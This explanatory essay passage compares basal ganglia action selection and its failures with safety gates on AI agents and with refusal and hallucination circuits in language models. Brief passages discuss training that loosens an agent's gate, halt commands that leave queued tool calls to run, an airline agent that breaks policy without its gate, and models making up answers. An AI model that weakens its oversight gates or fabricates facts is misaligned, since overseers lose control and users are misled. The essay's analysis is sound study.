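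Dopamine makes the D1 neurons more responsive to their inputs and the D2 neurons less so. Prescott and colleagues represent the steady background level of dopamine with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the inputs to D1 neurons by $1 + \lambda$ and the inputs to D2 neurons by $1 - \lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the D1 multiplier from 1.2 to 1.4 and decreases the D2 multiplier from 0.8 to 0.6. Both changes reduce the inhibitory output, so more dopamine makes release easier.

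In the simplified formula, this amounts to raising $k$. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, so the action with a salience of 0.3 goes ahead alongside the one with 0.6. Gurney and colleagues call selection at high dopamine "promiscuous".

The level of background dopamine in this model therefore makes every action easier or harder to release. Raising the task ceiling in KAIJU, the control layer for AI agents, has a similar effect, except that its caps on individual tools stay in force. The basal ganglia model has no such caps, so extra dopamine weakens the inhibition of dangerous and harmless actions alike.

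### A robot with too little or too much dopamine

Prescott and colleagues first varied $\lambda$ in a simulation without a robot. They gave two of five channels every combination of saliences from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and repeated this at dopamine levels up to 0.5. To turn each channel's output $y$ into a movement, they used a gate

$$e = 1 - \frac{y}{c}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, where $c$ is the output when no action has any salience. At $e = 1$ the action runs at full strength, and if the output falls only to half of $c$, it runs at half strength. The gate can therefore open partway, and it can open for two actions at once.

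At dopamine levels ($\lambda$) from 0.04 to 0.15, most competitions ended with a gate partly open and none fully open. Clean selection, with one action fully released and the others fully held, was most common at around 0.22. Above that level, losing actions increasingly leaked through. No level of dopamine gave clean selection when two actions were both highly salient and evenly matched. Low dopamine left both partly or fully held, and high dopamine partly released both.

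The robot was a small wheeled Khepera with a gripper, in a walled arena. Its task was modeled on the behavior of a hungry rat in a new place. While its simulated fear was high, the robot had to find a wall and follow it. As fear fell and hunger rose, it had to pick up a foil-covered cylinder and drop it in a lit corner. Five actions competed for control: seeking a wall, following it, seeking a cylinder, picking one up and putting it down. The researchers set by hand how much each sensor reading and each drive contributed to an action's salience.

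Prescott and colleagues ran 116 two-minute trials at 18 levels of dopamine. All 30 trials at dopamine levels between 0.20 and 0.28 succeeded. That is a good result for a robot, but, as they point out, it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

At 0.12 and below, the robot moved slowly and never completed the task. At 0.03, it sat still for an average of 38 seconds per trial while its simulated drives were strong enough to warrant movement. Sometimes the circuit withdrew an action before it had finished. In 80% of trials at 0.12, the robot gripped a cylinder but failed to lift its arm. The lowered arm blocked its infrared sensors, so the robot treated the arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until time ran out.

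At high dopamine, the losing actions interfered with the winner. At 0.31 and above, the robot sometimes closed its gripper on empty air because commands from another action had stopped the arm from going low enough. It then looked for another cylinder and missed again. More than half the trials failed at 0.40 and 0.43, and all of them failed at 0.46.

The same setting could work or fail depending on how hungry the robot was. At $\lambda = 0.15$, successful robots took longer to find their first cylinder than unsuccessful ones, averaging 67 seconds compared with 52. The extra searching made them hungrier, and the stronger drive pushed the weak release signal past the threshold. At 0.40 and 0.43 the pattern reversed. Successful robots found a cylinder after 37 seconds and unsuccessful ones after 63. At these settings, growing hunger made the leaks worse. A threshold tested at one strength of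 drive may therefore fail at another.

Prescott and colleagues also ran 90 trials with a filter that fully released the winning action and blocked all the others. At levels 0.40 and 0.43, the robot needed an average of 21 separate bouts of behaviour to complete its first round of avoidance and foraging without the filter, and about nine with it. Seven would have been enough. Without the filter, a faint command to seek cylinders kept nudging the robot off course while it followed a wall. It lost sight of the wall, the salience of wall-following dropped, and the circuit switched to another behaviour. So partial release did harm mainly by changing what the robot sensed next, which changed its next decision.

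A software checker that can only return "allow" or "deny" resembles the filtered version and avoids this fault, but that does not make all-or-nothing selection better in general. Prescott and colleagues (2006) mention a robotic survival task in which a version of the basal ganglia model had better selection properties than a standard winner-takes-all rule.

The robot also did better than the simulation without a body, selecting cleanly in 89–95% of its decisions at intermediate dopamine, against 73–81% for the simulation. The circuit was nearly the same, but the robot's own behaviour seldom took it into situations with extreme saliences. Its better record depended partly on how rarely it met such inputs, and an attacker who could choose its inputs could present them more often.

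### Robots with the same selector in 2026

The humanoid described earlier, which switches between walking and drawing, uses a selector that also derives from the 2001 model. *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* builds the selector in Nengo, neural simulation software whose basal ganglia network cites that model. Excitation from the subthalamic nucleus acts through synapses with a time constant of 2 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds for inhibition from the striatum, so the shared brake takes effect faster than the release of any one action.

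The robot is a simulated Unitree H1, a full-sized humanoid. It walks, draws a figure 8, pulls in its arm and walks again. This switching is a clear but limited demonstration of disinhibition. The experimenters scripted the schedule of commands, and the robot's pelvis is fixed in place while the arm moves because the system has no balance control yet. The designers also had to add the arm-retraction step to put the arm in a safe position before the robot walked, because the selector could choose between the two actions but could not make the switch between them safe.

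*The value of information and the emergence of communication* tests the selector on robots that acquire some of their behaviour themselves. Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots, must find a patch of food that they can detect only by driving over it. Three channels compete for control of each robot. Two are built-in reflexes, one for exploring and one for avoiding obstacles, and the third is a neural network that a genetic algorithm improves over 150 generations. The circuit releases a channel when its GPi output falls below 0.4.

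The selector was steady, switching only twice in 1,000 steps between two channels with equal, noisy inputs, while a rule that always picked the larger input switched 500 times. But the robots did better without it. They spent 59% of their time on the food when the network alone controlled them, compared with 36% in the best version with a selector. The obstacle reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle, even when both needed to be on the same patch. More importantly, the reflexes took control in about a third of all steps in one version and disrupted the network's search.

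In the 36% version, evolution could also adjust the selector's own settings. In all three runs it weakened the obstacle reflex, reducing the weight that links the obstacle detector to avoidance from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79. The algorithm rewarded only time spent on food, and nothing protected the reflex. For AI agents, this is more worrying than the lower score. If training can adjust a gate and rewards only the finished task, it rewards loosening the gate whenever the gate gets in the way. Three runs of one task are weak evidence, and this reflex was often a mistake, but the incentive to loosen the gate does not depend on whether the reflex is useful for safety.

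### Stopping an action after its release

A released action tends to stay released. The thalamus and cortex form a loop with the basal ganglia, and this loop gives the winning action extra excitation that further raises its salience. Redgrave and colleagues argue that a selector needs some persistence, because otherwise an animal caught between food and water would keep switching and get little of either. In the 2024 simulations, a rival sometimes needed 176% of the current action's salience to displace it. Waiting for a rival to take over is therefore a poor way to stop an action in an emergency, and the brain seems to have separate mechanisms for stopping.

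The hyperdirect pathway is the fastest of the basal ganglia pathways. It runs from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus and on to the output nuclei, bypassing the striatum. In the classical account, this pathway cancels an action on its own. Giossi, Bahuguna and colleagues, in *Arkypallidal neurons in the external globus pallidus can mediate inhibitory control*, explain why that account is now in doubt. After a stop cue, the subthalamic nucleus fires a fast, brief burst, but this burst comes before the basal ganglia output that suppresses the thalamus, not during it, so another mechanism apparently has to complete the cancellation.

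The leading candidates are arkypallidal cells, neurons in the GPe that send inhibitory fibres back to the striatum. They receive input from the subthalamic nucleus, so they are well placed to act after its burst. In the simplified formula, a subthalamic burst might add 0.3 to every output. This would raise the leading action's output from zero to 0.2 and stop the action, but its salience would still be 0.6 when the burst ended, so the circuit would release it again. Arkypallidal cells instead weaken the release signal itself by reducing the striatal term. Halving $k$ to 0.5, for example, also gives an output of 0.2.

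An operator's command to halt an AI agent could have the same problem. If the command suspends the agent but leaves an approved tool call queued, the call may run as soon as the suspension ends.

Giossi and colleagues compared the routes in a simulated network of spiking neurons. Each trial began with a "go" cue, and the network acted when firing in the thalamus reached 30 spikes a second. The stop signal was extra stimulation to chosen cells, which arrived 70 milliseconds after the cue. The trial counted as a successful stop if the network did not act within 300 milliseconds.

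Without any stop signal, the network failed to act in 4% of trials. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus raised the rate only to 11%. Stimulating the arkypallidal cells raised it to 41%, and stimulating the D2 neurons at the start of the indirect pathway raised it to 71%. Stimulating all three together raised it to 77%, not much above the rate for the D2 neurons alone.

The researchers then silenced the arkypallidal cells to see how much the other routes relied on them. Stopping fell from 10% to 1% when the stop signal went to the subthalamic nucleus, and from 70% to 53% when it went to the D2 neurons. In this network, even the fast route's small effect depended mostly on the arkypallidal cells, which were supposed only to assist it. Arkypallidal cells inhibit both populations of striatal neurons, but they reduced the firing of the D1 neurons more. This shifted the competition towards the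 indirect pathway and raised GPi output.

These percentages are not estimates for a real brain, because Giossi and colleagues chose the timing and strength of the stop signal by looking at how often the network stopped. A stronger subthalamic burst might have done better. The simulations also don't establish that the arkypallidal signal comes later in an animal, since the experimenters set the timing of the stimulation. But the simulations do cast doubt on whether a brief burst to the output nuclei is enough, which is a reason to build both a stop that cancels the release and one that reinforces the hold.

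### Whether the choice happens downstream

The chapter in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* favours a different account of the whole process, which it calls late selection. On this view, the basal ganglia adjust many motor pathways at once, some up and some down, rather than picking a single action. Circuits in the midbrain and spinal cord then combine these adjustments with other signals to determine what the body does. The direct and indirect pathways supply something like votes for and against each action, and an action can go ahead despite many votes against it if it has enough in favour.

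One argument for this view is that D1 and D2 neurons associated with the same action tend to be active together, whereas a simple selector would activate the D1 neurons of the winning action and the D2 neurons of the losing ones. Another is that, in several studies, the firing of output neurons varied gradually with the positions of particular muscles. A rat also has enough output neurons for such detailed control, far more than its hundreds of muscles.

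The selection model can accommodate some of this. It never required the gate to be all-or-nothing, and in the Khepera robot a later stage added up whatever commands got through. Prescott and colleagues accept that the brainstem may make a further, late selection. Their robot had no such late selection, which may be one reason small leaks did it so much harm. Redgrave and colleagues also wrote in 1999 that selection probably occurs throughout the brain, and claimed only that the basal ganglia settle conflicts between systems that are far apart.

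There is also independent evidence that the circuit can at least select actions. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, built a network from anatomical measurements of monkeys and adjusted it to match the activity of neurons at rest. The network selected actions even though its direct and indirect pathways overlap heavily, as they do in the animals. But the modellers gave it competing inputs to select from, and the circuit may do something else in a moving animal.

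The mouse study described earlier, in which removing suppression made the animals impulsive, complicates both accounts. *Action suppression reveals opponent parallel control via striatal circuits* reports that the two pathways were active together during movement but opposed each other while the mice had to keep still. D2 neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a region tied to sensation and movement, suppressed tempting actions towards the opposite side of the body. A computer model of the task predicted that another part of the striatum had learned to promote these actions, and the researchers confirmed this by silencing D1 neurons in the neighbouring dorsomedial region. One region therefore mostly suppressed the actions while another promoted them, which is hard to reproduce with a single contest between identically wired channels.

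For anyone copying the design, the disagreement matters most when the basal ganglia strongly inhibit an action. If they are the gate, that action does not happen, but if they only adjust what later circuits receive, a strong enough signal from elsewhere could still produce it. In an AI agent built the second way, one component would lower the scores of risky tool calls and another would choose the action with the highest score, so the agent could still make a risky call if every alternative scored worse.

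The most often cited finding on basal ganglia damage does not decide between the two accounts. The chapter in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* notes that lesions tend to impair the control of a movement under way without preventing the animal from starting one, and counts this in favour of late selection. But a gate that could no longer hold movements back would not prevent them from starting either. The more informative test is whether an animal that loses the output neurons makes movements it would otherwise have withheld.

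## What happens when the brain's inhibition fails

Monkeys that temporarily lost part of the SNr made eye movements they could not withhold. But in monkeys that lost part of the GPi, the main effect was slower reaching, and surgeons have destroyed part of the GPi in patients without causing excessive involuntary movement.

### Eye movements that monkeys could not withhold

Most of these experiments use one of two drugs. Muscimol activates the same receptors as GABA, so it silences neurons much as strong inhibition would. Bicuculline blocks those receptors, so inhibition has much less effect. Both drugs wear off, so researchers can compare the same animal with and without its inhibition.

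In 1985 Hikosaka and Wurtz silenced the SNr of monkeys by injecting it with muscimol, and the monkeys made saccades that they could not withhold. *Eye movement is controlled by basal ganglia-induced GABAergic inhibition* compares this with injections of bicuculline into the superior colliculus, where the SNr's inhibitory fibres end. Bicuculline blocked the effect of the inhibition there, and the monkeys again made irrepressible saccades, repeatedly and towards the side opposite the injection. The similar results are good evidence that the SNr supplies the inhibition that holds eye movements back.

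These saccades were false releases, and they were complete movements because the colliculus and brainstem could still produce a saccade without the SNr. Some excitation must still have been driving the saccades.

### Flinging limbs, chorea and tics

In people, damage to the subthalamic nucleus on one side of the brain can cause hemiballism, in which the limbs on the other side make large, involuntary flinging movements. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons, so the damage removes part of what keeps them firing. Early in Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder, the striatal neurons that begin the indirect pathway die. This pathway normally raises the inhibitory output, and the loss of these neurons results in chorea, a stream of brief, irregular, involuntary movements.

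Both disorders fit the rate model, in which faster firing by the output neurons means less movement and slower firing means more. But Magnusson and Leventhal (2021) point out in *Revisiting the “Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery”* that these disorders helped shape the model, so they cannot count as independent confirmation of it.

A milder loss of subthalamic activity has mixed effects. In *Subthalamic nucleus stabilizes movements by reducing neural spike variability* (2022), researchers used a drug and engineered receptors to reduce the activity of the nucleus in three monkeys trained to reach for a lever and pull it. On some trials, a light signaled the monkey to move. On others, the monkey had to wait at least 1.5 seconds and then start without a cue. Two of the monkeys started the uncued movements sooner than before and succeeded less often on those trials. A weaker hold would explain the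 early starts, but not why all three monkeys took longer to complete the cued movements.

Tics can arise when the output neurons are healthy but the release signal is faulty. Bicuculline blocks the inhibition between neurons in the striatum, so they fire when they should be quiet and silence the output neurons on their channel. In the selection formula from the previous section, this falsely raises one action's salience.

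In *Common neuronal mechanisms underlying tics and hyperactivity*, Israelashvili, Yael and colleagues (2020) tested this by injecting a drug into the striatum of 38 rats, 18 in the motor part and 20 in the limbic part, which deals with reward and motivation. The motor injections caused tics, while the limbic ones mainly made the rats move around more. Earlier studies had shown that the site of a motor injection determines which part of the body has the tic. The drug spreads less than about a millimetre, and the changes in neural activity stayed largely within the injected region. A fault in one channel therefore seems to release that channel's movements while most others stay inhibited.

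A tic may need a driving signal as well as a loss of inhibition. *Dysfunctions of the basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamo-cortical system produce motor tics* (Caligiore, Mannella and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer model in which a tic depends on how dopamine signals interact with activity in the cortex. The model reproduces recordings from an experiment by McCairn and colleagues, who injected bicuculline into the striatum of two monkeys and recorded from several brain regions at once. The abnormal activity began in the basal ganglia, and the motor cortex and cerebellum followed at about the same time as each other. In the model, either stimulating or inhibiting the motor cortex could make tics less frequent.

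### Parkinson's disease as a false hold

In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine die. This weakens the direct pathway and strengthens the indirect one, which should increase the inhibitory output. People with the disease move slowly (bradykinesia) and may have trouble moving at all (akinesia). In gate terms, this is a false hold, because the person intends a movement but the circuit does not release it properly.

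Much of the evidence supports the rate model. Magnusson and Leventhal cite recordings from monkeys given MPTP, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, in which the output neurons fired faster than normal. Patients with Parkinson's disease also have higher firing rates in the GPi than patients with other neurological disorders. When researchers used light to activate each pathway separately in mice, activating the indirect pathway suppressed movement, and activating the direct pathway restored walking in mice that had lost their dopamine. Destroying the subthalamic nucleus relieves parkinsonism but causes hemiballism in healthy people. The rate model explains both results because the damage reduces an output that is too high in parkinsonism and normal in healthy people.

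Other recordings do not fit, because several groups found no significant change in output firing rates in monkeys with clear parkinsonian symptoms. Most patients also have tremor or stiff muscles, which involve extra muscle activity. Kase, Zimnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Movement-related activity in the internal globus pallidus of the parkinsonian macaque* that few studies have examined how parkinsonism changes GPi firing around the time of a movement. The release should happen then, so resting firing rates may not reveal the fault.

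The delay before a movement may not be the main problem either. Williams (2023), in *Basal ganglia functional connectivity network analysis does not support the ‘noisy signal’ hypothesis*, studied seven patients who pushed a joystick with and without their medication. On cued trials, they took an average of 444 milliseconds to start without medication and 411 with it. The movement itself took 915 milliseconds without medication and 652 with it. The figures may understate the delay in starting, because Williams analysed only cued trials with a response within 700 milliseconds. Still, the difference was much larger for the movement itself, which suggests that the disease affects more than the moment of release.

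Treating a false hold can cause a false release. The standard Parkinson's drug, levodopa, raises dopamine but can cause involuntary movements called dyskinesias. One of Williams's patients had tremor without medication and dyskinesia with it. Raising dopamine in the foraging robot described earlier also let unwanted actions through.

### Removing inhibition by degrees

Researchers who study diseases or injections usually see a circuit before and after damage, with little in between. Francis, Gibeily and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibitory circuit motifs in Drosophila larvae generate motor program diversity and variability*, could remove inhibition gradually. They worked with the nervous systems of fruit fly larvae, which have no basal ganglia but still produce the patterns for crawling after being isolated from the body. In these patterns, a wave of activity travels from tail to head for forward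 crawling, or from head to tail for backward crawling.

Forward and backward waves normally stay separate. In 15 preparations, Francis and colleagues counted 339 forward and 382 backward waves, and never saw two waves in the middle segments at once. The end of a backward wave overlapped slightly with the start of a forward one near the tail in about 4% of cases.

The researchers then gave the larvae's inhibitory neurons a light-sensitive channel that shuts them down, and recorded from three motor nerves while making the light brighter. In six preparations, dim light produced more frequent bursts of activity and brighter light stopped the rhythm. The rhythm returned when the light went off. In four other preparations, which kept only a few tail segments, the motor neurons became more active while their rhythm collapsed. In an intact larva, the muscles would have received many signals, but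 without the rhythm needed to crawl.

Francis and colleagues also built a computer model. As they weakened all the inhibition in it, the motor programs for forward and backward waves first began to overlap, then the bursts became more frequent, and finally the rhythm collapsed. The overlap is still a prediction for live animals, because recordings from real nervous systems showed only the extra bursting and the collapse.

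The model helps explain this order because its inhibitory neurons do separate jobs. Some detect the command to crawl in one direction and block waves from starting in the other. Without them, forward and backward waves overlap. Others detect a wave in progress and prevent a second from starting behind it, and without them waves in the same direction overlap. A third group sits inside the small circuits that generate each segment's rhythm, and the rhythm collapsed when Francis and colleagues removed only that group.

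Whether lost inhibition releases a well-formed action or a disordered one seems to depend on which inhibition is lost. If only the selector fails, the circuits that produce each movement are still intact and can produce it whole, as in the monkeys' saccades or the rats' extra walking. Some tics in Tourette syndrome are elaborate actions, such as touching objects, gesturing or repeating words. If the circuits that produce a movement lose their own inhibition, the movement becomes disordered. The fly larvae described earlier, whose whole bodies contracted when researchers silenced one type of neuron, may be an example. Hemiballism and chorea are harder to place, because the damage is in the selector but the movements look disorderly. A damaged selector might release pieces of several movements at once.

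If the gate on an AI agent fails, the agent can still produce a well-formed action, such as a correctly formatted bank transfer, because the software that blocks a tool call plays no part in writing it. A transfer that should not have happened may look just like a legitimate one, whereas doctors can see that a flinging arm is a fault.

### Destroying part of the output nucleus

In a pallidotomy, a surgeon destroys part of the globus pallidus, usually the GPi, to treat a movement disorder. The surgery is stereotaxic, meaning the surgeon uses three-dimensional coordinates to reach a target deep in the brain. Under the simple gate account, reducing inhibition this way should relieve parkinsonism but risk releasing unwanted movements.

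*The functions of the basal ganglia and the paradox of stereotaxic surgery* (Marsden and Obeso, 1994) reviewed the effects of surgical lesions in Parkinson's disease, two of which were puzzling. Lesions of the globus pallidus reduced patients' rigidity and tremor without regularly causing dyskinesias. Lesions of the motor thalamus, which receives the basal ganglia's output, should have made patients slower but apparently did not. Marsden and Obeso concluded that the basal ganglia belong to a "distributed motor system" that can work, imperfectly, without their feedback. They also allowed that the operations might have caused subtle, unnoticed defects.

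Magnusson and Leventhal report later findings that pallidotomy also relieves chorea, levodopa-induced dyskinesias and dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. If the GPi holds movements back, the operation should make all of these worse. Patients who were slow before the operation tend to move faster afterwards, while those who still moved at a normal speed tend to slow down.

Hemiballism is especially hard to explain as a simple loss of inhibition. Damage to the subthalamic nucleus removes some of the excitation that the GPi receives, and the limbs fling about. Destroying GPi neurons more directly removes the inhibition they provide, yet it usually does not cause these movements. If involuntary movement came simply from too little inhibition, destroying GPi neurons should be at least as bad as damaging the subthalamic nucleus.

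Patients are an imperfect test, however, because their circuits were abnormal before the operation and the surgeon leaves part of the GPi and all of the SNr intact. Temporary inactivation in healthy monkeys avoids the first problem. Desmurget and Turner (2010), in *Motor sequences and the basal ganglia*, trained two monkeys to move a joystick out to a target and back four times in quick succession. In some blocks the targets came in an order the monkeys had practised for months, and in others the order was random. The researchers then made 19 injections of muscimol into the part of the GPi that deals with limb movement.

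After the injections, the monkeys' movements became slower and fell short of the targets, by similar amounts in both kinds of block. They still performed the practised sequence fluently. Before the injections, 78% of the later movements in that sequence began too soon to be reactions to the target. Afterwards 70% did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The random blocks also tested for false releases. When a random order began like the practised one, the monkeys sometimes continued the practised sequence by mistake. If the GPi had been holding this habit back, silencing it should have made the mistake more common. The rate was 25% before the injections and 19% after, again not a significant difference. The monkeys did become more likely to stop partway through a trial. Desmurget and Turner acknowledge that the small injections may have missed some of the relevant neurons,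 but the injections silenced enough of them to slow every kind of reach.

*The Globus Pallidus Pars Interna in Goal-Oriented and Routine Behaviors* reports a similar result in two monkeys after experimenters silenced the GPi on both sides of the brain. The monkeys still chose well between familiar targets, though more slowly. However, they could not learn which of two new targets was better. This suggests that the GPi matters more for learning what to do than for restraining actions the animal already knows.

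The contrast with the SNr experiment may come from differences between eye and arm movements. The SNr inhibits the colliculus directly, and the colliculus can produce a saccade with little further help. An arm movement depends more on commands from the cortex, which removing inhibition does not supply. The earlier mouse results partly support this, since silencing the SNr interrupted the mice's reaching. Treating the monkeys' saccades as typical of every movement the output nuclei affect would be a mistake.

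### Why misfiring may do more harm than silence

One explanation for the paradox is that irregular firing does more harm than no firing at all. *Diabetic striatopathy* (2023), a review of a complication of diabetes that affects the striatum and can cause chorea, describes recordings from the GPi of a patient undergoing pallidotomy. The neurons fired more slowly and less regularly than those of unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. Neurons fired similarly in another patient, whose striatum had been damaged by small strokes. The low rate alone would fit the simple gate account, but pallidotomy lowers the rate further and relieves the chorea. The review therefore suggests that the frequent pauses cause the movements. Each pause acts as a false release signal, and destroying the neurons stops these signals.

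Deep brain stimulation also supports this idea. An implanted electrode delivers rapid, continuous pulses to the GPi or subthalamic nucleus, and the benefits are very similar to those of a lesion in the same place, even though the pulses activate the fibres leaving the nucleus and a lesion destroys their source. Both treatments stop the irregular pattern of activity from getting through. *Surgical Treatment of Dyskinesia in Parkinson's Disease* (2014) therefore suggests that dyskinesia may depend more on the pattern of GPi activity than on its level, though it also considers an imbalance between different zones of the nucleus.

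Extra inhibition can also make the thalamus fire, because some thalamic neurons produce a burst of spikes as they recover from strong inhibition. A parkinsonian GPi that fires in bursts could therefore trigger activity in the thalamus instead of suppressing it, which a destroyed GPi could not do. Magnusson and Leventhal think these rebound bursts may matter more after dopamine loss, but studies disagree about how common they are.

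Their own proposal concerns timing. They compare activity in the motor cortex during a movement to a swinging pendulum, and signals from the thalamus to pushes. A push in the direction of travel makes the swing larger, and the same push half a cycle later makes it smaller. If the pendulum passes its lowest point at speed $v$, its energy per unit of mass is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

At a speed of 2, the energy is 2. A push that adds 0.5 to the speed raises the energy to about 3.1, and one that subtracts 0.5 lowers it to about 1.1. On this view, the basal ganglia make movements larger and faster by adjusting when the thalamus pushes.

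Some evidence suggests that they control timing in this way. In singing finches, a spike from the equivalent of the GPi silences its thalamic target for only about 5 milliseconds, and over several seconds the target fires more than before. In mice, researchers used light to stimulate thalamic fibres in the motor cortex during a reach. Four pulses a second knocked the paw off course, though it partly recovered. Ten made the paw oscillate, and 40 almost stopped it.

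In Parkinson's disease, neurons in the basal ganglia and cortex tend to fire together in beta rhythms, at about 13 to 30 cycles a second. The cortical activity behind a monkey's reach rotates only two or three times a second, so a 20-cycle rhythm would push on it about eight times per rotation, often at the wrong moment. Pallidotomy would remove both the badly timed pushes and the useful ones. This explains why slow patients speed up after the operation and faster ones slow down, and it fits the results in healthy monkeys. But Magnusson and Leventhal concede that their model does not readily explain chorea or dystonia, which are half of the paradox.

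Williams's recordings count against the general idea that the basal ganglia disrupt movement by misfiring and sending out noise. If they did, variable activity in the network should accompany variable muscle activity, especially in untreated patients. Williams found more variability in the network when patients were off their medication, but this variability correlated with muscle activity only when they were on it. Off medication, the basal ganglia seemed to be functionally disconnected from the cortex. The evidence is limited, because only three of the seven patients had muscle recordings and the study concerned Parkinson's disease rather than chorea.

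Another explanation is that other parts of the brain also hold movements back. The thalamic reticular nucleus, a layer of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus, receives signals from the motor cortex and inhibits the motor thalamus. Magnusson and Leventhal suggest that after a pallidotomy, the cortex may regulate the thalamus partly through this nucleus. The primate motor thalamus also contains its own inhibitory neurons. When they wrote, nobody had measured activity in the motor thalamus after a pallidotomy, so how much these neurons compensate is unknown. Backup inhibition would explain why the operation does not release every movement, but not why chorea improves. The misfiring explanation still seems better for that, despite Williams's results.

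Removing a faulty gate is still not a good general remedy. Pallidotomy works because the rest of the motor system can move the body fairly sensibly without the part that the surgeon destroys. The airline agent described earlier lacked comparable competence, and without its gate most of its changes to records broke the airline's policy.

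## Whether language models refuse or answer by default

The gate that restrained the airline agent was ordinary software outside the language model. Models also refuse on their own, and researchers have traced how some of these refusals arise. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses by default when it may not know the answer to a question and answers if it recognises the subject, but it answers potentially harmful requests by default and refuses if it detects the harm. Not every model refuses by default when it lacks knowledge, and a model's refusal rate alone does not show which default it has.

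### How recognising a name releases an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Haiku through its features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a medical symptom. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and used it to map which features strengthened or weakened others on a particular prompt. They then checked the maps by turning features up or down in Haiku itself. The maps gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

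In one case, the researchers had Haiku continue a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. It wrote "pickleball", a reasonable guess for a system trained to continue text, because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. When the researchers put the question in chat format, with turns for a human and an assistant, Haiku apologised and replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name.

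In the chat version, features related to sport still pushed the model to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly to apologise. Features that are generally active in conversations between a human and an assistant, whatever the question, excite this group. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the "can't answer" features are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, excite them further.

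Michael Jordan's name has the opposite effect. It activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". This is disinhibition, as in the basal ganglia, because recognition suppresses the features that were suppressing the answer. The drive to say "Basketball" in particular comes separately, partly from features tied to Jordan and partly from a general tendency to name a sport when the question mentions one. Similarly, a pause in the SNr permits an eye movement, while the cortex supplies much of the drive.

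The "can't answer" features differ from the basal ganglia's output neurons in two ways. The neurons keep firing when nothing is happening, whereas the features depend on the chat format, and without it Haiku guessed pickleball. Also, when the basal ganglia hold back a movement, nothing has to replace it, but a language model that holds back an answer still has to write something. Its refusal must therefore compete with the answer, which makes this hold partly like the contest between channels described earlier.

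Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing its features directly. Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty but are not full refusals.

Other results fitted less well. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question should have made Haiku refuse, but apparently this was not enough. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Such large changes may make a network behave in ways that its ordinary activity never would, so the experiments are better evidence that these features can control a refusal than that they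 usually do.

### Hallucination as a false release

A language model hallucinates when it makes up false information. At least one kind of hallucination in Haiku is a false release, in which the model recognises a name and answers without having the necessary fact.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. They also asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, and Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper of his.

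None of the "known answer" features that Lindsey and colleagues had identified were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. As they turned these features down, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually refused. The release signal had responded to a familiar name, but the question required a particular fact about Karpathy. They are unsure whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a guess based on familiarity.

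*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found related evidence in two other models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers separated errors that draw on what a model has stored about the subject from errors that do not. In an error of the first kind, a model might give Obama's birthplace as Chicago because the two names often occur together. These errors used the same internal recall process as correct answers, and the researchers could not reliably tell the two apart using the model's internal state.

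Associated errors also occurred mainly with popular subjects. In Llama, they made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about highly popular ones. Training a model to refuse worked well for errors unconnected to the subject but did not help much with new associated errors. A gate that opens for familiar names would therefore be least effective against the false answers that look most like true ones.

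However, familiarity did not explain most of the errors. Of Llama's 8,787 wrong answers, only 1,406 (16%) were associated with the subject. The prompts were also unfinished sentences rather than chat questions, so the model may have had no default refusal to lift, in which case its hallucinations were not "false releases".

### Detecting an unfamiliar name without refusing

The recognition signal seems to exist before a model learns to refuse. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that responded almost exclusively to one group. One feature responded to Michael Jordan, and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent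 film "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and then changed them in the chat version. Gemma 2 2B normally refused some of the 100 questions about unknown subjects. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time, while turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training had apparently connected an existing recognition signal to refusal.

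The small effect of the "known" feature is some evidence against the idea that Gemma 2 refuses by default. If recognition lifts a default refusal, strengthening the feature should make the model answer many more questions. Refusals have less room to fall in a model that refuses only some questions, but the larger effect came from adding a reason to refuse.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) found that the same small Gemma model made up answers about roughly 70% of invented subjects, even though its internal state contained the information it needed to refuse. A simple classifier reading that state could separate invented subjects from real ones without error from the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards.

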